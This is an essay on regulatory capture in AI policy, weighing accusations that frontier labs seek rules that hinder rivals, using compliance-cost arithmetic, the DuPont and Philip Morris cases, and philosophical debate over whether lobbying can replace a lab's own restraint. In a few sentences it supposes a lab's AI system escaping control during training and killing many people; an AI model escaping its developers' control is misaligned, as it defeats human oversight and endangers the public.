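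A yearly audit is a fixed cost, meaning that a firm pays about the same however much it sells. Such a cost need not raise prices directly. It helps a large firm mainly by causing smaller rivals to leave the market or never enter it. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs* examines the range of fixed costs for which excluding rivals this way is profitable. If the cost is too small, the rivals stay and the large firm has spent money without benefit.

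Profit-seeking firms often have sincere allies. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983), with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups never needed to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping them.

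The alliance also affected what the law prohibited. A ban on Sunday sales closed the shops but did little to stop drinking, which suited the bootleggers. People who fear AI and labs that sell it could likewise agree on a safety law while wanting different things from it. If the labs have more influence over the details, the advocates may get a law that burdens small companies but barely slows large ones.

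The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in a 2023 essay, in which the bootleggers are executives who would profit from barriers to competition. His own firm invests in AI startups and later helped found a super PAC network that campaigned for light regulation. A post called *Reverse regulatory capture* describes the tactic of accusing others of capture to defeat a rule. The accusation may still be correct, but the accuser's motives need as much scrutiny as the lab's.

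### A fixed cost and an exemption

An illustration shows how much the size of a firm matters. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year for auditors, lawyers and reports. The largest firm in the table has revenue of $65 billion, Anthropic's reported annual rate in August 2026 according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | With an exemption below $500 million |
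|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |

Without an exemption, the law would probably close the smallest firm. Exempting firms with less than $500 million in revenue would save it but would not help a firm with exactly $500 million, whose burden would still be 130 times the giant's as a share of revenue. If that firm closed and half its sales went to the giant, the giant would gain $250 million in revenue. At a 20 percent profit margin, that would bring in $50 million in profit, more than twice what the giant pays to comply.

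The exemption also discourages growth. Suppose a firm's profit before compliance is 20 percent of its revenue. With revenue of $499 million it earns nearly $100 million, but if it grows to $500 million it must pay the $20 million and earns only $80 million. It needs revenue of about $599 million to earn as much as it did before. A law could avoid this by phasing in its duties, or by funding public inspectors with a fee proportional to revenue.

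An exemption also makes the law less protective. If the exempt firms account for 5 percent of the industry's risky activity, the law in the running example reduces total risk to 0.24 percent instead of 0.20 percent. That difference may be acceptable if the exemption keeps competitors in business. But a firm with little revenue could use investors' money to train a highly capable model, and exempting it would then be a mistake. Because revenue is a poor measure of danger, a threshold based on computing power or development spending suits an extinction risk better.

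The example has little bearing on competition between the largest labs. Anthropic gains no advantage over OpenAI from a cost that is a similarly tiny share of each company's revenue. A new company may need to spend a billion dollars to train a frontier model, so $20 million in compliance costs would add only 2 percent to that. Vipra and Korinek (2023) conclude in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the high cost of developing the most capable models already pushes the market towards monopoly.

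### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, whereas many public arguments about capture in AI assume that big labs want too much regulation. Only three discussed the use of regulation to limit competition. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, and none then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

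The interviews covered the ways in which companies influence policy. These came up most often:

| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss, for example by presenting a company's own safety policy as a model for law | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Paying for research, or supplying the computing power it needs | 10 |
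| Information management | Withholding facts about models and training data, or publicising only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to successful founders and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing officials through press coverage | 7 |

These numbers count the interviews in which interviewees raised each channel as important. They do not measure how well each channel works, and 17 interviews are too few to rank channels with similar counts. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

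One of the three who discussed competition said that labs were not yet seeking regulatory barriers because they had not turned AI into a successful business. That no longer applies, at least to Anthropic, which has a reported $65 billion in annualised revenue. Another thought such barriers made no sense when training runs cost billions, and that reason has become stronger. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company could benefit more cheaply by getting its existing practices written into law, so that only its competitors had to pay to catch up.

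*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how safety techniques can become arguments against binding rules. Its best example is evaluations, the tests labs use to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. Labs call these tests rigorous when they promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level, but call the science of testing "nascent" when legislators propose requirements. During the debate on SB 1047, Amodei gave the immaturity of the science as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary promises look more scientific, while legislators keep waiting for the science to mature.

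The two claims can both be true. A test might be good enough to warn a lab that its model could help with a cyberattack, but too unreliable to decide whether the lab has broken the law. A better sign of good faith is whether a lab changes its position as the evidence improves. By 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted mandatory rules based on what models can do, so neither was still citing immature science as a reason to wait. Yew and Judge claim only that evaluations can also serve a company's political interests, not that they fail to protect people.

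A similar pattern appears in open-source AI. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, arguing that such software is important to innovation, and the final law contains a partial exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought similar exceptions in California's SB 1047. The public does benefit from models that anyone can study and adapt. But "open-source AI" has no settled meaning, and a company that gets to define it can make an exemption cover its own products.

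Other critics see a wider problem. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasts the industry's support for government testing led by industry experts with its opposition to SB 1047. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) go further and call the companies' control over regulation and public debate a threat to the rule of law. These critics fear that capture will leave labs with too little regulation, whereas the venture capitalists who warn of capture fear it will produce regulation that only the labs can survive.

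### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Get the White House Off Its Back* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Amodei replied in a blog post that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from its main requirements.

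The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left that post. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast Sacks co-hosted that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated his charge and said a federal agency would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China.

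Amodei answered that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains. According to Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down while helping smaller ones, either by exempting companies with low revenue or low training costs or by covering only the most advanced models. Kahn largely sided with him. He argued that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to obey many rules that big chains probably find easier to follow, and that the city's diners are better off with food safety laws.

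Amodei's answer works well for the disclosure laws that existed when Sacks first accused Anthropic. SB 53 costs large labs little and exempts most startups from its main requirements, so it could hardly protect Anthropic from competition. The answer is weaker for approval before release, which Anthropic proposed in June 2026. During a three-month wait for approval, an established lab would lose some sales of its newest model but could keep selling its others. A challenger that spends $50 million a month and has nothing else to sell would lose $150 million. An exemption for small companies would not help if the challenger's model was above the computing threshold. A legal deadline for decisions would reduce this disadvantage, but only if the agency had enough staff to meet it.

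Some safety requirements also favour one way of doing business. Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls, so it can monitor users and switch a model off. A developer that publishes its model's weights can do neither once other people have copied them. Anthropic could easily comply with a law requiring every developer to be able to shut down all copies of its models, but such a law could make open publication impossible. SB 1047 raised this worry until lawmakers limited its shutdown requirement to copies that the developer still controlled. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weights models while dealing with their particular risks. Those risks are real because nobody can recall a dangerous open-weights model after its release, so a law that burdens open publication is not necessarily a favour to Anthropic.

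Anthropic's support for limits on chip exports to China is easier to explain by commercial interest. The limits restrict what its Chinese competitors can build, and Anthropic gives up little because it already refuses to sell to companies based in China. The limits may also slow the AI race, as Anthropic says. Its lobbying for them is therefore much weaker evidence of its sincerity than a request for limits on its own models.

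The technology industry's history is evidence against Sacks's claim. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) wrote that the industry had been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades". Large technology firms more often found ways round existing laws. There are exceptions, such as Mark Zuckerberg's 2021 suggestion that websites should be protected from lawsuits only if they had adequate systems for finding illegal content. Facebook had already spent heavily on such systems. But Ball opposes a central AI regulator, so he would have had good reason to cite a history of firms shaping rules to their own advantage if there had been one.

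Ball worries more about industries that AI threatens. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could press a powerful AI agency to protect their incomes, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's advice. Such rules would not make a rogue system less likely, and they would take up the time of officials who should be looking for one. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws a broader conclusion from such dangers, that laws written for a single technology entrench its biggest firms and that general law, such as liability for harm, is usually enough. Relying on general law gives lobbyists fewer rules to influence, but it leaves the risk of extinction to courts, which can act only after the harm has occurred.

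### Whether capture could raise the risk of extinction

Regulatory capture usually costs the public money. Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, argued in a discussion of Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that capture could also make an existential catastrophe more likely. He thought people campaigning for strict rules had written very little about this possibility. He also thought the regulation that the most worried campaigners want might lead to totalitarian control of AI. It might also put governments in charge of making AI safe, and they could be worse at it than companies.

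Ngo was replying to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had just left OpenAI and had argued that regulation often goes wrong but that the world would be in even more danger without it. Kokotajlo answered that he had himself called capture the most likely outcome. He feared a "selective pause", in which rules stop everyone except the large labs that most need to stop. He said his disillusionment over this was part of why he left.

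In the running example, a selective pause would achieve little. If the exempt labs account for 80 percent of the risky activity, the rule lowers total risk only from 1 percent to 0.84 percent. If half of the activity it covers then moves to the exempt labs, risk rises to 0.92 percent. Meanwhile, the exempt labs would have lost many of their competitors, and the public might believe that somebody had dealt with the danger.

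Kokotajlo concluded that a simple pause is harder to capture than a complicated scheme of tests and safeguards, because it gives lobbyists fewer details to change. But a simple rule is more likely to stop harmless work. Legislators who want a law that distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones have to accept some of the complexity that lobbyists exploit. Kokotajlo also doubted that a general pause could pass. At a minimum, he wanted labs to tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe.

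A captured rule could also reduce risk by accident. Vipra and Korinek note that companies in a more concentrated market might be more careful, as most of the race models would predict. But compliance costs would drive out small companies, which are mostly not in the race, and the leading labs would keep racing one another. The rule would reduce risk only if it kept out a well-funded challenger that was about to join the race.

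### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, promised to stop making them if the evidence showed a danger to health, but it spent years opposing regulation and cut back its search for substitutes around 1980.

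DuPont changed sides in 1986 and called for a worldwide limit on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Early in March 1988, DuPont's chief executive told three US senators that the science did not justify a dramatic reduction. Later that month, after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over much of the world, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments later agreed on a full phase-out.

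James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in "There's Money in the Air" (1997) that DuPont's change of policy was good business. Many companies could make CFCs, which sold cheaply. Substitutes needed research that few companies could match and would sell for much more, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. A global ban created a market for substitutes and protected DuPont from a law that bound only American producers and left foreign ones free to take their customers.

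Self-interest does not fully explain DuPont's behavior. In 1986 the company had no substitute ready for the main uses of CFCs, and it would hardly have cut back its research if it had long planned to profit from a ban. New evidence and the threat of American regulation both seem to have mattered. Whatever DuPont's motives, the public gained enormously. A United Nations scientific panel reported in 2023 that ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. Some substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

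DuPont could give up a product that made up only a few percent of its sales and replace it with a more profitable one. A frontier lab has no such substitute, because the capable systems it fears are its main business. It might gain, though, if it invented a safety method that the law then required. Puller (2006) models this incentive in regulated industries and finds an opposing one. A firm may innovate to bring about a standard its rivals will struggle to meet, or it may hold back because regulators who see what it can do will demand more of it.

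### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris made about half the cigarettes sold in the United States when it began supporting federal regulation of tobacco around 2000. It later helped negotiate a bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and their alliance closely fits Yandle's pattern. Its smaller rivals Reynolds and Lorillard fought the bill, which opponents called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's leading brand. Congress passed the bill in 2009.

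The opponents had a point, because the law restricted advertising, which made it harder for other brands to win over Marlboro smokers. It also required federal permission for new tobacco products while letting existing ones stay on sale. It gave the Food and Drug Administration power over the contents of cigarettes but forbade the agency to ban them or reduce their nicotine to zero. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, who studied Philip Morris's internal documents for a 2005 article, found that the company had also hoped regulation would make it look more responsible and help it in court.

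The public also gained from the law, which banned most flavoured cigarettes and misleading labels such as "light", and let states continue to restrict sales more strictly than the federal government did. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to cut smoking by 11 percent among minors and 2 percent among adults within a decade. Smoking among the young has since fallen by much more, but most of that decline can't be credited to the law because taxes, vaping and changing habits also contributed. The law's biggest gap was menthol, which it left to the Food and Drug Administration. The agency proposed a ban in 2022, but the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025.

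DuPont and Philip Morris both expected to profit from rules that also helped the public. The ozone treaty that DuPont supported became stricter as the evidence grew, until it phased out CFCs, while the tobacco law that Philip Morris supported protected cigarettes from a federal ban. An AI law that required audits but forbade regulators to stop a training run would resemble the tobacco law.

### Firms that backed climate rules

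In "The Enemy of My Enemy" (2020), the political scientist Amanda Kennard argues that a firm may support costly climate regulation because it would hurt the firm's competitors more. Suppose, for example, that a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a coal plant emits 1 tonne. A charge of $30 a tonne adds $12 to the gas plant's cost per megawatt-hour and $30 to the coal plant's. If coal plants set the market price, that price rises by $30 and the gas company earns $18 more per megawatt-hour.

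The gas company gains, customers pay more, and the public gets cleaner air and a lower risk of climate damage. The company's advantage comes directly from causing less harm, so the rule has to raise rivals' costs to work well. A lab with better safeguards should likewise find a strict safety law easier to obey than a careless lab would. A law is more suspicious when it raises rivals' costs for reasons unrelated to danger, such as by requiring paperwork that burdens a harmless startup but is easy for a large legal department.

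Corporate support did not guarantee a law. In 2007 companies including DuPont, General Electric and Duke Energy joined environmental groups in asking Congress to cap greenhouse gas emissions. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would at first have given away most emission permits, many of them to electricity customers and industry. The Senate never voted on it.

### Judging a lab's proposal

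In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone alleging it must give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from that interest towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended and caused the change. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the regulation's benefits but leaves some. The tobacco law looks like weak capture. Researchers could examine the company's intentions because lawsuits had forced it to release internal papers.

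Neither side's case against the labs meets this standard yet. Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 led lawmakers to weaken the bill's enforcement, which shows that Anthropic had influence. To prove capture, a critic would also have to show that the original enforcement was better for the public and that Anthropic objected for its own benefit. Sacks would have to name a law that Anthropic shaped to serve its own interest, but the state laws he complained about mostly burden Anthropic and other large labs. OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels is better documented, but the documents don't show whether the rules it wanted would have served the public less well.

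Legislators have to act long before anyone could assemble such proof. They can learn a good deal from the text of a proposal by asking whether it would make the lab do more than it already does, whom it exempts, who writes the standards, and whether it blocks stricter laws. These are the answers for three measures that labs proposed or endorsed:

| | SB 53, endorsed by Anthropic | OpenAI's federal blueprint, June 2026 | Anthropic's federal proposal, June 2026 |
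|---|---|---|---|
| Does it demand more than current practice? | Little, but it makes the practice compulsory | Yes for audits; little for federal testing | Yes; the government could block a release |
| Who is exempt? | Companies below $500 million in revenue, from the main duties | Less capable models, from federal testing | Models below a threshold of computing power |
| Who writes the standards? | Each lab writes its own framework | Each lab writes the framework that auditors check | Outside testers assess four dangers; the government decides |
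| Does it block stricter laws? | Only those of California's cities and counties | Yes, state laws | Only if Congress passes a "rigorous" law |

A proposal that adds to a lab's obligations may still hurt its rivals more. Exempting small companies partly addresses this problem, but is risky if the exemption covers a dangerous model. Outside evaluators are a better check than a framework the lab wrote itself, provided the lab does not choose and pay them. Yew and Judge compare lab-hired evaluators to credit rating agencies, which had a reason to give good ratings to the banks that hired them.

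Provisions that block stricter laws deserve the closest attention where the danger is uncertain and growing. A weak first law does limited harm if legislators and regulators can strengthen it later, as governments did with the ozone treaty. But if it also forbids the states to go further, it can leave the public worse protected than before, and by the time legislators try to strengthen it, the labs that asked for it will be richer and harder to overrule.

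## Whether lobbying can take the place of restraint

A lab could propose a strict law that gave it no advantage and, until the law took effect, keep doing everything it would forbid. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether such conduct is wrong, mostly in relation to climate change.

### Johnson's duty to organise

Baylor Johnson (2003) argued in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* that people who use an overused resource have no duty to cut back alone. Their duty is to work for an agreement that makes everyone cut back, usually a law or a treaty, and to obey it once it exists. Johnson therefore rejected the common view that each user must cut back to a level that would be sustainable if all users did the same. In a pasture like Hardin's, a herder who removes an animal leaves grass for her neighbours' animals to eat, so her sacrifice has no reasonable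 chance of saving the pasture. She has no other reason to make it, because one herd does no damage by itself.

He applied this to companies too. He thought nobody could expect them to adopt costly environmental measures voluntarily, since that would put them at a competitive disadvantage, but that firms that actively oppose collective agreements "fully deserve our condemnation". People made a very similar argument about Anthropic in 2025.

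Johnson thought organising was less futile than lone restraint because a neighbour's animals can eat the grass a careful herder saves, but the neighbour cannot take the benefit of her campaigning in the same way. This is less true of AI lobbying, because opponents can cancel out a lab's lobbying much as competitors can replace the output it gives up. The two super PAC networks tried to cancel out each other's efforts in the Bores primary.

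Johnson did see some value in individual restraint. He thought it could encourage people to persist with slower political work, convince others that a campaigner is sincere, and show which new ways of living are practical, a role he called "pioneering". But he warned that restraint may become wrong if people practise it instead of organising.

He based the duty to organise on a general duty to promote the common good, which leaves open how much time or money anyone owes. Elizabeth Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, agrees but adds that people who would otherwise contribute to such a harm must take reasonable precautions, including trying to establish a collective solution. On her account, a frontier lab has a reason to lobby that a bystander lacks, because the lab is helping to create the danger. A single letter supporting a bill would hardly satisfy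 the lab's duty to take precautions.

### Hourdequin's reply

Marion Hourdequin answered Johnson in 2010 by arguing that integrity recommends "congruence between one's actions and positions at the personal and political level". *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Hedberg 2018) defends a version of her argument and illustrates it with a plantation owner who campaigns against slavery while keeping slaves. A lab that asks for a legal limit on its models while exceeding that limit seems open to the same charge of lacking integrity.

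Hedberg allows exceptions. Al Gore may fly around the country to campaign on climate change, because his flights could lead to far larger cuts in emissions. An activist who already does everything anyone could reasonably expect need not reduce her own emissions as well. A lab might claim Gore's exemption by arguing that it must build powerful models to get them regulated. It would have to show that its campaign needs those models and is likely to prevent more harm than they cause. A lab whose federal lobbying and election pledge come to about 0.04 percent of its annualised revenue would find the activist's exemption harder to claim.

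Hourdequin also had a practical reason for valuing integrity, and it applies to companies even if integrity cannot matter to a company as it matters to a person, who has a character to keep whole. People doubt the sincerity of a politician who votes for environmental laws but lives a lavish, polluting life, and legislators may likewise doubt a lab that ignores the rule it recommends.

In *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011), Johnson conceded that individuals must reduce their emissions, but only to a limited extent and to support their main duty to organise. He did not think they had to cut back to the level that would be sustainable if everyone adopted it. In *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2011), Hourdequin replied that they still disagreed about how much one person's example achieves. She argued that other people learn something from a person's restraint, and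 that restraint can change a collective problem into one that is easier to solve.

Whether she is right depends on what other labs stand to gain by racing against one that holds back. Suppose two labs each choose between restraint and racing. If both hold back, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 2. A lab that holds back alone gets 0 while its rival gets 3. Each lab should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. A visible precaution that raises the rival's estimate from 60 to 70 percent would change its choice. But if a lab that races against a careful one gets 5 instead of 3, the rival does better by racing whatever it believes, and setting an example won't change its choice. The preference for a joint pause that Hassabis and Amodei expressed suggests the first set of payoffs, but neither has had to act on it.

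### From a driver to a frontier lab

Johnson limited his argument to cases in which no single user can damage the commons. He excluded what he called atypical cases, in which one person's use is harmful whatever others do. His argument fits one driver's emissions well, but it does not fit a lab whose own system might escape its control and kill large numbers of people.

In the running example, the lab contributed 0.25 percentage points of risk before it took any precaution. If that is a risk of extinction in a world of eight billion people, it amounts to 20 million expected deaths. The lab's restraint removed 0.08 points, which prevented 6.4 million of those expected deaths. The inputs are invented, but they would have to be too high by a factor of thousands for the lab's contribution to be as small as a driver's.

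Some of the danger resembles a commons problem. When each lab shortens its safety testing to keep up with the others, no single decision may do much harm, and a lab that tests for longer may only fall behind. Johnson's reasoning fits that problem better than it fits an escape during training. His reply to another objection is more relevant to an escape. The objection is that if herders need not hold back, murderers need not either, since one murderer's restraint does not stop the rest. Johnson answered that every murder has its own victim and is wrong regardless of what other people do.

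Johnson found a different case harder, in which people throw pebbles onto a pile that is slowly crushing an innocent person. No single pebble does any harm, and nobody can save the victim by refusing to throw one. He still thought throwing was wrong, and gave three considerations that might distinguish it from overgrazing.

One of them was how much a person would lose by refusing. He was inclined to excuse people who would lose their lives or the basic means of living, but said greed was no excuse. A lab's bankruptcy falls between the two. Its investors would lose a great deal of money, but most of its researchers could find other well-paid work, so the loss is closer to missing out on a reward than to destitution.

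He also considered whether somebody else would pick up the pebbles that one person declined to throw, as careless labs might serve a careful lab's customers. He thought this made refusal less useful but had little moral weight by itself. The most important difference, to him, was that people already agree they should not help to kill the innocent but have not agreed how much grass each herder may use. Most people presumably accept that a company should not gamble with everyone's life, so AI looks more like the pebbles than the pasture. A defender of the labs could answer that nobody has agreed on how much risk is too much, and that society has permitted AI research for decades.

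A lab may also say that if it stopped, someone worse would build the same system. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed this excuse in 1973 with the example of George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers him a job developing them and tells him that the other candidate would do the work with more zeal. Williams denied that this settled the matter, because he thought George had a special responsibility for what he himself does. Many people would agree with Williams about one chemist but hesitate when the alternative is a higher chance of extinction. If a lab's presence makes disaster less likely, leaving would protect its conscience but put other people at greater risk. This argument for staying works only as long as the lab is more careful than whoever would replace it.

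### Heath and Reich on what a business owes

Two writers on business disagree about what a firm should do when the rules are bad, but neither supports a firm that only lobbies.

The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that firms should be allowed to seek profit because competition usually makes society better off. *The Corporation's Place in Society* (Rauterberg 2016) explains that when a market fails, a firm can enrich its shareholders without contributing to society's efficiency. Heath forbids managers to exploit such failures because, as he says in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), doing so undermines the benefits that justified seeking profit. He also lists a duty not to oppose regulation that would correct a market failure. A risk of extinction is an extreme market failure, since the lab and its customers take the gains while everybody bears the danger.

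Heath's *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* gives an example of competition under bad rules. In 1994, soon after Hungary privatised its food industry, doctors traced an epidemic of lead poisoning to paprika. Some manufacturers had been grinding old paint into the spice to improve its colour, and others had to follow to keep their place in the market. Heath thinks a business should behave like a good athlete, who doesn't cheat just because her opponent does, even if she loses.

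The paprika case helps test whether lobbying can replace restraint. A manufacturer might sincerely campaign for a ban on lead paint in food while still selling paprika that contains it. Few people would think his campaign excused him, even if he were right that his customers would otherwise buy equally poisonous paprika from someone else.

Heath's critics say that his theory struggles in these conditions. Steinberg's *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* (2017) argues that it does not apply to real markets. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) argues that the theory demands too much of firms if they are to make real markets efficient, and too little if they give up that aim. It also notes that markets would not tend to become efficient if managers behaved well while everyone else kept exploiting market failures. A lone honest firm might therefore be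 ruined without improving anything, and Heath would need a reason other than efficiency to condemn the other firms, such as the fact that the paprika makers were poisoning people.

Robert Reich, US labour secretary under President Clinton, argued in *Supercapitalism* (2007) that competition for customers and investors left companies little room to sacrifice profit for the public good, and that praising or blaming them for their virtue distracted people from changing the rules. He agrees with the argument for lobbying to that extent, but he also thought that citizens should make the rules and that corporate money in politics drowns them out. By his reasoning, a lab should compete within the law and not try to influence it.

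Reich's view is difficult to apply to AI because the labs know things about their systems that citizens and legislators don't. A lab that stayed silent would leave the public to write rules without essential facts. A lab could respect much of Reich's concern by publishing its test results and answering legislators' questions while staying out of elections. Anthropic's pledge to Public First is harder to reconcile with his view.

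### How restraint can help a law to pass

Restraint can make a law more likely by showing that the industry can operate under it. Legislators in California could require published safety frameworks in SB 53 partly because the leading labs had already written them, so nobody could plausibly claim that the requirement would destroy the industry. This is Johnson's pioneering done by companies, but it also lets the first company to act shape what the law later requires.

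Adopting a precaution also changes what a company wants from legislators. Suppose a lab loses $1 billion a year in sales to careless competitors because of a safeguard. The lab would regain much of that revenue if a law required every lab to use the safeguard, so it has a financial reason to campaign for one. A lab that had skipped the safeguard would face a new expense under the same law. Lobbyists for the careful lab are therefore less likely to work quietly against the bill.

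Johnson noted that some firms adopt environmental measures early because they expect a law to require them. If the law doesn't pass, those firms have paid for an advantage they never get. By the same logic, a lab that prepared for the duties in SB 1047 lost that advantage when Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and each such failure gives labs another reason to wait. Lobbying and restraint therefore support each other, because labs risk less by restraining themselves early when regulation is a credible prospect, and their example makes the regulation look practical.

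### How restraint can prevent a law

Voluntary measures can also remove the demand for regulation. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in "Self-Regulation and Social Welfare" (2000). In their model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to pay to organise a campaign, and if they do, they compete with the firms to influence the law. Firms can prevent the campaign by cutting just enough pollution that organising one is no longer worth the money.

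Suppose a strong law is worth 100 to the public and winning it would cost campaigners 30, for a net gain of 70. If the industry voluntarily provides protection worth 75, a campaign could add only 25, less than it would cost, so nobody starts one. The public gets less protection than the law would have given it but is better off overall, with 75 instead of 70, and the industry avoids the stricter law. Maxwell and his colleagues identified conditions under which both sides gain in this way.

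They also examined American data on toxic chemical releases and found that firms cut them more where conservation groups had more members. That fits the idea that companies restrain themselves when they feel threatened by regulation, though places with many conservationists may differ in other ways.

The public's gain in the example depends on the industry keeping its word. If there is an even chance that firms will drop the measure once campaigning stops, and it is then too late to start again, the expected value of the protection is only 37.5, and campaigners should have held out for the law. This is a real possibility, since Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause two and a half years after making it. The saving on campaign costs is also trivial compared with a risk of extinction, so a voluntary measure that gave even slightly less protection than an attainable law would be the worse choice.

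In "Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?" (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether modest measures reduce the demand for rules. They ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, varying what participants learned about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

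These were responses to survey scenarios, and people who lobby or legislate for a living may be harder to satisfy. But the result about participation suggests that one careful AI lab weakens the case for a law less than a joint promise by the whole industry does. On that evidence, the White House accord is a greater threat to legislation than Anthropic's delay in November. The accord did not end the effort in Congress, where Lori Trahan was still strengthening her bill two months later, though nobody can tell whether the bill would have moved faster without the accord.

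What a company says about its restraint may also matter. In 2025 Amodei cited the labs' existing safety policies as a reason to make such policies mandatory, while OpenAI cited its voluntary commitments as a reason for California to require less.

### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

If labs restrained themselves together, they might not need a law. Two American industries tried this after disasters, with very different results.

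In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to adopt. At first the program had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for members that ignored it.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies. In "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000), they reported that members had improved more slowly. Membership may have given companies a better reputation without requiring much of them. Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents at members' plants. The difference makes sense, because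 an explosion is expensive for the plant's owner, while pollution mainly harms the neighbours.

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect and rate each nuclear plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO's president revealed the ratings at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, where a chief executive with a bad plant had to face his peers. Poor ratings could also raise a company's insurance costs.

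Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO does not deserve all the credit, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules over the same period. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's warnings had little effect for years. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the plant owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the two top executives soon left.

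| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do members compete for customers? | Yes | Very little; most had regional monopolies | Yes, intensely |
| Would one member's disaster threaten the others? | To some extent | Severely | Probably severely |
| Who inspects? | Nobody from outside, at first | Teams of experts from across the industry | A few outside evaluators, by invitation |
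| What happens to a careless member? | Little | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs, and possible action by the NRC | Bad publicity |
| Can a regulator shut it down? | Only under general environmental and safety law | Yes | No settled power to do so |

Rees's title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. Labs may feel something similar after the attack on Hugging Face, which increased the pressure on all of them. But electricity companies could share what they learned without losing customers to one another, and state regulators usually let them recover the cost of safety work through their prices. A lab that told its competitors how it had made a model safer might help them overtake it.

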